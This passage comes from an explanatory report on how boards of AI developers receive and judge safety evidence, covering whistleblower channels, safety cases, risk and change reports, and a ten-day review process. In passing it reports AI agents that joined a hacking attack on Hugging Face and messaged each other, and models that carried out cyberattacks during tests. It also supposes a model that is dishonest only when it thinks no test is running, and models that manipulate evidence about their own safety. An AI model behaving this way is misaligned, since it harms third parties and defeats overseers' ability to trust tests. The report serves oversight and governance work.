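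But the investigation covered only the agents, not the people supervising them. OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR's team examined date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the May observations. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope. METR's team could therefore explain why agents joined the attack but could not find out why staff let the test continue.

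OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of AI models for its experiments. It admitted that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that it had made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging them from inviting investigators, but it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission shows that an evaluator can feel pressure even when it isn't paid.

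The Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw OpenAI's review, has the authority to find out who knew what, but it may not be impartial. To be thorough, it would have to examine why the regular reports OpenAI had promised it did not alert its own members. An outside investigator would be better placed to do that.

### California's anonymous reporting channel

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). Among other things, they wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board. California's SB 53 now requires something close to this.

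Since January 2026, large developers have had to provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53.

1. The employee sends a report without giving a name.
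2. The company updates the employee every month on its investigation and on any action it has taken.
3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

OpenAI's directors would receive these reports, and so would Zico Kolter, the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, who is entitled to any safety information the directors are sent.

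This is an improvement, because managers can no longer decide that such a report is too minor for the board. But a warning sent on 27 June might not have reached directors until the end of September, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. A company could avoid this delay by sending urgent reports to the board committee the same day.

The threshold is also high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who thinks the company is monitoring its tests poorly may be unable to argue that the danger is that large. They could still report that the company is breaking its published safety framework, but only if they know what the company promised. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that they could never really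 tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

Executives as well as directors receive the anonymous reports, and they might guess who wrote one if only a few people knew about a particular failed test. The channel also doesn't cover most other employees, or companies that only use AI, so the airline's engineer would have to rely on whatever confidential line the airline had chosen to set up.

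### Private meetings and direct contact with staff

Directors can hear about problems without waiting for a report. The New York Stock Exchange requires the audit committees of most companies it lists to meet periodically with internal auditors, separately from management. A chief audit executive who has found that the research team skipped a safety test can tell the committee without the head of research in the room.

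These meetings work best when every committee meeting includes one. If an auditor has to ask for one, the chief executive will know that something is wrong and may try to find out what. But the auditor can only pass on what they know, and most developers' safety frameworks give internal auditors no role in AI safety. As of early November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also did not have to follow the exchange's rule, because neither had yet listed its shares.

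The other option is for directors to talk to staff directly. Each quarter, a committee member could ask five people, including someone who answers alerts at night, what worries them most. The member should choose the five, because managers would tend to pick people who make a good impression. In OpenAI's case, a director who had spoken to the right responder in late June might have heard about agents sending each other messages. However, the director would have had to recognise the importance of this when the leaders of incident response did not.

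Direct contact has a mixed record at OpenAI. According to Robertson and Lopatto, the process that led to Altman's dismissal in 2023 began when Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, told Toner about serious concerns. The directors therefore learned of concerns that Altman probably would not have told them about. But WilmerHale found that they then dismissed him without a full inquiry or a chance to respond. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him.

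Staff who contact a director may be wrong, hold a grudge or know only part of the story, so directors who hear a serious allegation in private need a way to check it, such as asking the internal auditors to investigate. Directors should also avoid giving orders to the staff they meet, because an engineer with two bosses may not know whose instructions to follow.

### Whether employees dare to speak

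All these routes depend on staff believing they can use them safely. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job.

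Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI denied mishandling information and published a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak in ways that used to be normal.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared. A company has to be able to discipline people who leak secrets, particularly if foreign spies may be targeting it. But an employee deciding whether to warn the board will judge the risk by what they think happened to the last person who spoke up. OpenAI could reassure staff by letting someone independent of management review the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets.

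California's SB 53 offers limited protection to staff who report dangers to outside evaluators such as METR. It bans retaliation against safety staff who report dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or colleagues with the authority to investigate, but it does not list outside evaluators. Companies that invite evaluators in should tell employees in writing what they may share, so that staff don't have to guess.

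### What evidence would settle the dispute

Both cases come from OpenAI, and lawsuits and journalists have exposed far more about it than about most of its rivals. The cases show that warnings can fail to reach a board in several ways, but not how often this happens, which a company could measure fairly cheaply.

Internal auditors could take 50 serious incidents from the engineers' own logs and trace each one up the reporting line, recording who heard about it, when it reached a director, and whether anyone had played it down along the way. They would need to start from the logs because the board's papers include only the warnings that reached the board. If directors had heard about 45 of the 50 within days, the defenders of reporting lines would be largely right about that company. If directors had heard about only 20, the company would be losing warnings at about the rate in the invented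 example.

The auditors should also check some alerts that staff dismissed, since the June alert at OpenAI might not have been in a log of serious incidents. If a developer published the results each year, investors and regulators would have better evidence than a description of its committees.

For OpenAI in particular, three documents would answer much of what is still unclear:

- the full WilmerHale report
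- the committee's record of when it first heard about the Hugging Face incident and the earlier alerts
- any board papers that mentioned the two employees' concerns about monitoring

METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. They would also need staff emails, on-call records, board papers and permission to interview the people who decided to let a test continue, to find out why a warning didn't reach the board.

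## What a board should be given, and whether it can review it in time

An honest warning is of little use to directors if it arrives after the launch. Developers release models every few weeks or months, while many boards meet once a quarter. If releases fall at random between quarterly meetings, the average wait for the next one is about 45 days. A board that acts only at those meetings must either delay models by that long on average or approve them after customers have started using them. Critics therefore call board review a formality.

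Defenders of board review say the problem is the documents boards receive and the time they have to review them. They argue that directors don't have to repeat the engineers' tests. In their view, a few directors could decide within days if they received short documents written for the purpose, had agreed beforehand what would stop a release, and already had the power to stop it.

### How testing time has shrunk

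A board can review safety evidence only if staff have had time to gather it. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. The company had spent about six months on safety work for GPT-4. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

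In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess new models from months to days. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said automated tests had made its process more efficient.

Both newspapers relied largely on anonymous sources. OpenAI's reply is somewhat persuasive, because software can run thousands of tests overnight, but the GPT-4 tester was describing the work of finding out what to test for, which is slower.

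No developer appears to have published comparable figures for 2026. The nearest evidence concerns Anthropic's reviews of new models before its staff start using them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that these early reviews have a "much shorter duration" than its full assessments. They consist mostly of discussions among senior people, and most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic did not say how many days these reviews take. A board could ask, with every release, how many days testers had with the final version.

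### What a system card lacks

Developers already publish a system card with each major model, but a busy board that reads only the card may miss other safety evidence. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the company's system cards concentrate on one model's abilities. The risk report also covers safeguards, security and models that only staff use, and it gives an overall rating for each kind of risk.

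Directors need all of this earlier, because a system card comes out with the model, after executives have decided to release it. Customers and competitors will read the card, so the company leaves out security details that directors should see. The card also rarely records which staff opposed the release or what they wanted instead. For example, it could report that a model completed 24 of 100 hacking tasks without disclosing that the company's limit was 20 until the week before the release.

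### Safety cases

A safety case gives directors an argument they can check. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case consists of a claim the company wants the board to believe, the evidence staff have found, and an argument connecting the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the argument as a rule that links what people know or assume to the claim.

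Suppose, for example, that the airline claims its refund chatbot gets fewer than 3% of decisions wrong for every group of passengers. The engineer's test contradicts this, because it found an error rate of 22% for bereaved passengers. The airline then changes its plan so that the chatbot passes every claim involving a death to a member of staff and decides only the rest. The new safety case looks like this.

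| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gets fewer than 3% of the remaining decisions wrong | Its results in tests predict its results with real passengers | 4 errors in the 450 test conversations that did not involve a death, or 0.9%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be about 2% | Every test conversation was in English |
| It passes every claim involving a death to staff | It can recognise these claims from what passengers write | None | Nobody has tested this |
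| Passengers can get a wrong refusal changed | A person reviews every appeal within a week | Staff met the deadline for 38 of 40 appeals in a trial | Passengers who don't realise the chatbot was wrong won't appeal |
| Staff will notice if it gets worse | A weekly check of 200 decisions would reveal a large rise in errors | Two employees have the time and training to do it | A problem that affects few passengers could escape the check |

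The airline's solution depends on a new claim for which it has no evidence. A director doesn't need to understand language models to see the gap in the second row and ask for another test. The committee could also approve the chatbot for English only, which would deal with the weakness in the first row.

However, the people who write a safety case choose its claims, and they usually want the system to launch. This safety case has no row for fraudulent refunds, and a director might not notice the omission. A board should therefore ask someone outside the project which claims are missing.

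Engineers in safety-critical industries start a safety case early in development and keep it up to date until the system is retired. This also saves directors time, because a committee that has followed the case for months only has to check the last few rows before launch. If staff write the case in launch week, the board has to read all of it at once.

### Periodic risk reports

A safety case usually covers one system and one use, so a board also needs a regular view of the whole company. Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed that developers publish. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company issues one every three to six months, describing its position as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version in early December.

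The February report used the same headings for each kind of catastrophic risk:

| Heading | What a director can learn |
|---|---|
| Threat model | How the harm could happen, and how bad it could be |
| Relevant models | Which models the company examined most closely |
| Capabilities and behaviour | What those models can do, and what they tend to do |
| Risk mitigations | Which safeguards exist, and in many cases what has changed since the last report |
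| Overall assessment | How high the company thinks the risk is |
| Looking forward | What the company plans to monitor or improve |

Anthropic then summarised its conclusions in one table. It rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks of sabotage by its own models and of help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk of help with new kinds of weapon as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A director could read the table in five minutes and know which chapter to read first.

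Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is built more like a safety case. Its chapter on misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) makes eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. As thezvi notes, Anthropic acknowledges that several of the other claims would fail if this one were wrong, so a director with only an hour should spend it on the first claim.

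An hour isn't enough to read a full report, though. The August report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). At three minutes a page, it takes more than nine hours to read. Four such reports a year would take 37 hours, or 15% of the 242 hours the average public company director spends on board work each year. Realistically, a committee or its adviser would have to read the full report and tell the other directors what matters.

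Even so, writing the report seems to reveal problems. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during tests. It also disclosed that it ran 133 million contractor exchanges over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

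Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the case is also a warning to directors that a rating of "very low" means little if the people who chose it don't know that a safeguard is off. A board could ask for evidence that each safeguard was running on the day of the report, not just that it existed.

The bigger weakness is when the board sees the report. Anthropic's experts write it, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The two executives then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the staff's feedback. Under the 2025 policy, the board and the Trust received evidence before each release, but risk reports come out on their own schedule, so the company can release a model between reports. This supports the critics, although it is unusual for directors to get the staff's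 feedback as well as the executives' conclusions.

The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the danger anyway. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes this as a special case. The exception is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting. But directors have no vote on a report that simply underestimates the risk.

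### Change reports

A developer that updates its models ten times a year can't send directors 186 pages each time. A change report would cover only the differences from the last version the board approved. The US Food and Drug Administration already uses a similar idea for AI medical devices. It lets manufacturers agree in advance which changes they may make and how they will test them, so they don't need a new application for each change.

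For a new version of a model, the report could fit on a few pages:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed in the model | Two more months of training on programming tasks |
| What changed around it | It can now browse the internet, and free users have access |
| Test results, old and new | Hacking tasks completed rose from 14 to 16 out of 100 |
| Safeguards added, weakened or removed | One filter is off for 300 contractors |
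| Tests that staff did not repeat | Biology, because the new training contained no biology |
| Promises from the last approval | The company has fixed two of three security problems |

The fifth row deserves the most attention because staff who skip a test are assuming that the old result still applies, and they may be wrong. For example, more training on programming could make a model better at using biology software.

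Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) comes close to a change report. Anthropic issued it in April, between the February and August risk reports, and it covers one kind of risk for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. But it sets out the threat, method and evidence from the beginning, so a director would still have to work out what was new. Anthropic's policy requires such an update when the company releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks.

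Small changes can add up without anyone noticing. If four updates each raise a model's hacking score by three points, the score goes from 10 to 22 and passes a limit of 20, even though each report describes a minor change. The report should compare the new version with both the last release and the last version that had a full safety case. The committee could also require a new safety case at least once a year, and sooner if the total change passes an agreed size.

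Companies that buy AI systems can use the same form. A change report from the provider would have given the owner of the Irish bank's credit-scoring system a reason to test the update before using it. The bank's board would need to hear only about updates that affected an agreed limit.

### How directors can ask for more

Directors of Delaware companies can demand records beyond what managers send them. Section 220(d) of the state's company law gives each director the right to examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered".

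Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Delaware law would therefore let a director who doubted a test result demand the underlying records without the other directors' agreement. But no prominent case has settled whether the "books and records" a director may inspect include a model's raw test logs.

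The right also belongs only to directors. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so they depend on the company's policy and the trust's terms. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter does not sit on the company's board and relies on the agreement with California's attorney general. SpaceX's directors would have to rely on Texas law.

Even a fast lawsuit takes weeks, so section 220(d) can't help a director who has to decide within days. It works mainly as a threat, and a director who uses it will probably damage relations with management.

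A committee's charter, the document that sets out its duties and powers, is a better tool for everyday use. It could let members see any safety record within 24 hours, speak to any employee without a manager present, and hire experts at the company's expense. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, audit committees at US listed companies have been able to hire their own advisers, and the company must pay. An AI safety committee's charter could copy that wording.

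The committee should hire its expert well before it needs one. Finding a specialist, checking for conflicts of interest and arranging secure access could easily take a month. An adviser who already knows the company's tests could read a new set of results in an afternoon.

### What makes a review fast

Directors save the most time by settling difficult questions before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date. For example, if the committee decides in January that a model needs stronger security once it completes more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks, it doesn't have to debate in June whether a model that completes 24 needs it.

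However, good limits are hard to set. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. One of its thresholds for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which nobody can measure in a week. By Anthropic's measure, if models would normally improve 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

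Experts can also disagree about the result. In August, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached this threshold, though it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already reached it. To review a result quickly, a committee needs thresholds that two teams could check separately and get the same answer.

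Companies can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did with two of its own between the February and August reports. thezvi expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to do so than they do now, especially when a decision is pending. A committee could refuse to consider changing a threshold within 60 days of a release that the change would affect.

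A fixed template saves time because directors know where to look. If every pack has the same headings in the same order, a director can compare two packs and see, for example, that the security section has shrunk from three pages to one.

The most valuable page may be one that the safety team writes and managers can't edit. It would set out the team's disagreements with the release or, if there are none, the best argument against it. Managers could reply on the next page. At the airline, the directors would have learned from it that an engineer wanted another month of testing. Anthropic (2025) did something similar when it published a pilot risk report with reviews by METR and by an internal team whose job was to find weaknesses in the company's safety work. Staff who fear for their jobs may still write a bland page, so the committee should also talk to them in private.

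None of this helps if the directors can't meet. Many boards rarely discuss AI even at their regular meetings. Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), a survey of 772 directors and executives by a consulting firm, found that AI was on the agenda of every board meeting at 63% of organisations with high returns from AI, but at only 13% of those with low returns. (Heavy users of AI naturally have more to discuss.)

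But boards can act between quarterly meetings. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in the 134 days between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the policy requires the board to approve changes. If Anthropic followed that rule each time, the board approved a new version about every five weeks. A safety committee of three directors, with a rota like a hospital's, could review releases at least as often.

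The committee also needs the power to delay a release without calling the full board. One option is to let any member delay it for five days and a majority delay it for longer, with the full board able to overrule them. For a model that would earn $2 billion a year, a five-day delay would postpone about $27 million in revenue, which is substantial but less than the cost of many serious incidents. A member who used the power carelessly would soon lose the other directors' support.

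Finally, the committee needs to hear quickly when something goes wrong. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) advises boards to expect managers to escalate significant incidents. Anthropic promptly tells its board about a confirmed breach of its safety policy that creates a material risk, but the board hears about unconfirmed reports only once a quarter, so an urgent warning could wait while staff investigate it. A company could set its own 24-hour deadline, as Boeing did, regardless of what the law requires it to report to the state.

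### A ten-day release

In another invented example, a developer wants to release an update to its main model. The last approved version completed 14 of 100 hacking tasks, and the committee has set the limit at 20.

| Day | Who sends what | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The research team freezes the model and sends it to the risk team and an outside evaluator. The committee learns the planned date | Any later change to the model, which restarts the ten days |
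| 2–4 | The risk team repeats the tests that the changes could affect, and the evaluator runs its own | A score above 20, or an attempt by the model to leave its test environment |
| 5 | The chief risk officer writes the change report. The safety team writes its dissent page | A large difference between two teams' scores that nobody can explain |
| 6 | The committee receives the change report and the updated safety case. The safety team and the evaluator send their pages directly, and the whole pack is at most 15 pages long | A missing or late document |
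| 7 | Directors read the pack and send written questions. Their adviser checks the raw results | A refusal to show the adviser a record |
| 8 | The committee holds a 90-minute call, half of it with executives and half with the risk team and the evaluator alone | A serious question that nobody can answer |
| 9 | The committee records its decision and reasons | A decision by any member to delay |
| 10 | The company releases the model and starts closer monitoring | A serious incident. Staff on duty pause the model and tell the committee within 24 hours |

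The research team's test gives a score of 16, and the risk team gets 19. On day 4, the evaluator gets 22 after giving the model better tools. The release stops automatically, so no director has to read anything or confront the chief executive.

The head of research objects that the average of the three scores is 19, within the limit. The committee has already agreed to use the highest credible score, because a criminal would give the model the best tools available. The head of research has a better point about luck, which can easily move a score on 100 tasks by three or four points. The rules therefore let the evaluator run another 300 tasks while the model stays unreleased. If the score remains above 20, the company has to strengthen its security and start again at day 1.

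When nothing goes wrong, each director spends about 45 minutes reading, 30 minutes on questions and 90 minutes on the call. Ten releases a year would take each director less than 28 hours, or about 11% of an average director's time on the board. That is a serious but manageable commitment for three committee members, so lack of time is a weak excuse for approving routine updates without review.

### When ten days is not enough

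Ten days is probably too short for a model much more capable than the last one. Old evidence may no longer apply, and testers need time to discover new dangers, as they did with GPT-4. Independent reviewers also need time, and the table shows how long METR has taken to publish reviews of Anthropic's reports in 2026.

| What METR reviewed | Date of the report | Date of the review | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
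| Report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 29 days |
| February risk report, on automated research | February | 8 May | At least 69 days |
| August risk report, on misalignment | 14 August | 20 October | 67 days |
| August risk report, on automated research | 14 August | 5 November | 83 days |

Under its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR's (2026) review of the sabotage report was the only one to come out within about a month of the report it reviewed. The last review described Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days before the review appeared. That is longer than the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues cite as the typical gap between major models.

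The gaps overstate the work, since some of the time was spent agreeing on what METR could publish. More time also doesn't guarantee a more thorough review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work as relatively lightweight because they saw only the internal version of the report and not the data behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

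Outside review can still improve a document before it is final. Anthropic gave METR a revised version of the sabotage report on 3 March, and METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to change the public version of the February risk report. But directors who want an independent opinion before a major launch would need evaluators to start months before the report is finished, while the company is still training the model.

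Anthropic says it wants to move towards completing outside reviews before the board and the trust see a report, and may later require this. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request an outside review, but the trust had not used that power by the August report (Anthropic, 2026).

A review timed to the release would also have missed Anthropic's Model 2, which the company planned to keep for internal use. The model was somewhat more capable than anything Anthropic had released, and staff used it heavily. The committee should therefore review any model that could cross an important limit before staff begin to use it widely.

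The critics are therefore right about the largest jumps in capability if the board first hears about a model in the last ten days. A company can avoid this by agreeing in advance to give the board a change report for routine updates and to start the review much earlier for any model it forecasts will be near a limit.

### Directors who let AI read the papers

AI could read a 186-page risk report in minutes, and many directors already use it on their board papers. In *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), an executive whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year says AI mostly summarises papers and tidies up minutes. Lloyds Banking Group was the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of large UK companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its directors and executives reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyse material before important meetings.

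Supporters think AI could reduce directors' dependence on management. In *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, Jørgensen (2026) argues that directors will be able to do analysis that only managers could do before, and that courts and investors may therefore expect more of them. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, so the company would benefit if directors felt obliged to use it.

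AI is probably most useful to directors for comparing documents. A director could ask it to list every safeguard that appears in February's report but not in August's, with page numbers, and then check the list by hand. It could also point out that a summary gives a score of 17 where an appendix gives 24. But it can't find a failed test that managers left out of the papers.

Summaries are riskier. A tool that reduces 15 pages to one might drop the safety team's dissent because it takes up only a small part of the pack. If all the directors use the same tool, they may ask the same questions and miss the same problem. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that directors may rely too heavily on a tool few of them understand, and asked how anyone could test whether its answer was right.

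A company secretary could run a partial test by planting ten contradictions in an old set of papers. If the tool finds nine, directors can use it as an extra check, but they shouldn't rely on it if it finds only five. In either case, directors should read the dissent page themselves, since it takes three minutes.

Jørgensen cites a Deloitte study from July 2026, which found that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardised the use of AI in board work, and that most had no policy on it. Without a policy, a director might upload confidential details of an unreleased model to a personal chatbot account. The director's questions to the chatbot could also become evidence in a lawsuit.

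Directors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on employees, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. But it refers to an expert as a "person", and no prominent case has extended the protection to software. A director who approved a dangerous release because a chatbot's summary omitted the warning would be taking a legal and practical risk.

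Directors of AI developers who use AI to review safety evidence may also be relying on the model under review or a closely related one. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August report. According to thezvi, Claude raised a reasonable concern about whether Anthropic's training might have made the company's alignment tests less reliable, so the review had some value. But Anthropic warns in its policy that future models might be able to manipulate the evidence about their own safety. A board that wants AI to help it judge a model should use a model from a different developer and have a human expert check the most important parts.

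## Whether directors can judge the evidence and use their power to stop

Directors who receive good evidence in time can still approve a dangerous system because they misunderstand the evidence or don't want a fight with the chief executive. Board advisers writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog have seen both problems. Directors on some boards felt they knew too little about AI to push back on management, while those on others approved AI projects because nobody wanted to be the one who slowed things down.

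Defenders of board oversight point out that directors routinely oversee work they couldn't do themselves. A drug company's directors don't need to be chemists, and they can hire one. Defenders also say managers usually hold back a dangerous model before the board has to. Critics doubt that part-time directors can tell a strong safety argument from a weak one, and think a board that tried to stop a popular chief executive would lose.

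### How much a director needs to know

The airline's directors could have judged the refund chatbot with simple arithmetic and one good question about bereaved passengers. Directors of an AI developer get evidence that is harder to judge. Suppose a developer tests a new model's honesty in 1,000 conversations, the model misleads the user in 20, and the board receives a report with a score of 98%.

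In 900 of the conversations, however, the model's written reasoning suggests that it suspected a test, and it was honest every time. All 20 failures came from the other 100, so the model was dishonest 20% of the time when it seemed to think the conversation was real. A director who knows that models can sometimes recognise a test would ask for this breakdown, while one who doesn't would probably accept the overall figure of 98%.

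Directors need to know the common ways a test can mislead, because otherwise they depend on somebody else to raise the problem. They don't need to know how to train a model.

### What surveys of directors measured

Most of the evidence on directors' knowledge comes from surveys. Deloitte asked directors and executives about their boards for *Governance of AI*, and Marks, Abrash and Probst (2025) summarised the results. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) announced a report for which The Conference Board, a business research group, had executives rate their boards. The US directors' association NACD asked about time on the agenda in its *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), and Protiviti asked how boards were learning. The accounting firm EY instead read companies' filings for its *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures*.

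| Source | Who and when | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACD | Directors of public companies, published July 2025 | Whether the full board sets aside meeting time for AI | More than 62% said it did |
| Deloitte | 700 directors and executives in 56 countries, published 2025 | The board's knowledge of AI | 66% said "limited to no knowledge or experience", down from 79% in the previous survey |
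| EY | 80 Fortune 100 companies' filings up to July 2025 | Whether any director's biography mentions AI | 35% of companies, up from 23% in 2024 |
| Protiviti | 772 directors and executives, late 2025 | How the board is increasing its "technology savviness" about AI | Directors' answers included independent learning (55%), management briefings (46%), guest speakers and outside advisers (34%) and recruitment (7%) |
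| The Conference Board | 130 executives, published April 2026 | How fluent the board is in AI | 23% said highly fluent, 51% moderately, and 25% had low or no fluency |

These results are opinions, descriptions of what boards do, or claims in company documents, and none comes from a test of what directors know.

The figure is also the opinion of 130 executives who worked in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship, according to The Conference Board's *From Principles to Practice*. They may see how directors behave in meetings, but they may not know enough about AI to notice when a director is bluffing. The post on CLS Blue Sky Blog misreports the figure as the share of directors who "describe themselves as fluent", and credits EY with a two-thirds figure that matches Deloitte's.

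Surveys are unlikely to measure something as vague as fluency well, since they differ widely even on whether directors use AI. In a 2026 survey by PwC, 40% of directors said they used AI in their oversight role. OnBoard (2026), a company that sells software to boards, put the share using AI for board work at 92%. The two surveys worded the question differently, and OnBoard's respondents may be unusually keen on technology.

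Omar Khawaja, head of information security at the software company Databricks, told Fortune (2024) that board members often mistakenly think they know how AI works because they have used it. He compared this to watching a short cooking video and expecting to make the dish at home just as quickly.

Directors' low ratings of their own AI knowledge are probably more reliable than their high ones, because they have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance. In PwC's 2026 survey, 71% of directors said AI was the board capability most in need of strengthening. But a low rating can also come from someone who has learned enough to worry. Protiviti found that 56% of the organisations most advanced in AI named managing its risks as an obstacle, compared with 20% of beginners.

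A board could learn more from an exercise than from a questionnaire. For cybersecurity, EY found that 58% of the companies it examined disclosed simulations or similar exercises in 2025, up from 3% in 2019. For AI, a company secretary could give directors the papers from the week before a real incident at another company, with the names removed, and record their questions. If no director asks about the alert that mattered, the board needs help judging safety evidence.

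### Expert directors and their ties to the industry

One remedy is to appoint directors who understand AI, but few boards have done so. The Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27%. Only 21% of the executives it surveyed said their company planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise.

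EY's much higher figure of 35% is the share of companies with at least one such director. If 2.7% of all directors had AI expertise and companies chose them at random, about 26% of 11-member boards would have at least one. The two figures may therefore describe a similar situation.

Some of the apparent expertise is also limited. EY found that most companies that added AI experience to a director's biography did so for someone already on the board. The experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Both count as a mention of AI, but only developing software would help a director much with the honesty test.

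Real experts in AI often have ties to the industry. The new directors in EY's examples included the chief executive of an AI company and a partner in a venture fund that invests in AI companies. US stock exchanges' independence rules mainly cover a director's ties to the company whose board they sit on, so an investor in AI start-ups can count as an independent director of a bank while having a strong interest in banks buying more AI.

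Two OpenAI directors who knew the AI industry well have also had ties to other AI companies. Reid Hoffman, an investor, left the board in March 2023 because his investments in other AI companies could create conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models for security weaknesses and whose likely customers include AI developers. It would be hard to find someone with Kolter's knowledge and no such tie, and having one doesn't mean that his judgement is biased.

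Research on other industries is mixed on whether directors' expertise improves oversight. *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) found less manipulation of earnings at companies whose audit committees included independent directors with experience in the industry. *Financial Expertise of Directors* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2008) found that companies raised more outside finance after commercial bankers joined their boards. The increase was mainly at companies with good credit but poor investment opportunities, which suits lenders better than shareholders.

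Companies choose their own directors, so neither study proves that the experts caused the difference. Still, the results are consistent with each other if expertise helps except when the expert or their employer gains from a particular decision. A retired engineer or an academic without AI investments would then be a better choice than a serving AI executive. A developer should also ask its expert directors to sell any shares in rivals and suppliers, and to stay out of decisions that affect their other work.

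If a committee has only one technical expert, the other members may defer to that person on every technical question, leaving one person to decide in effect for the whole committee. Two experts with different backgrounds can disagree in front of the other members, which can help directors without technical knowledge find out where the evidence is weak.

### Hired advisers

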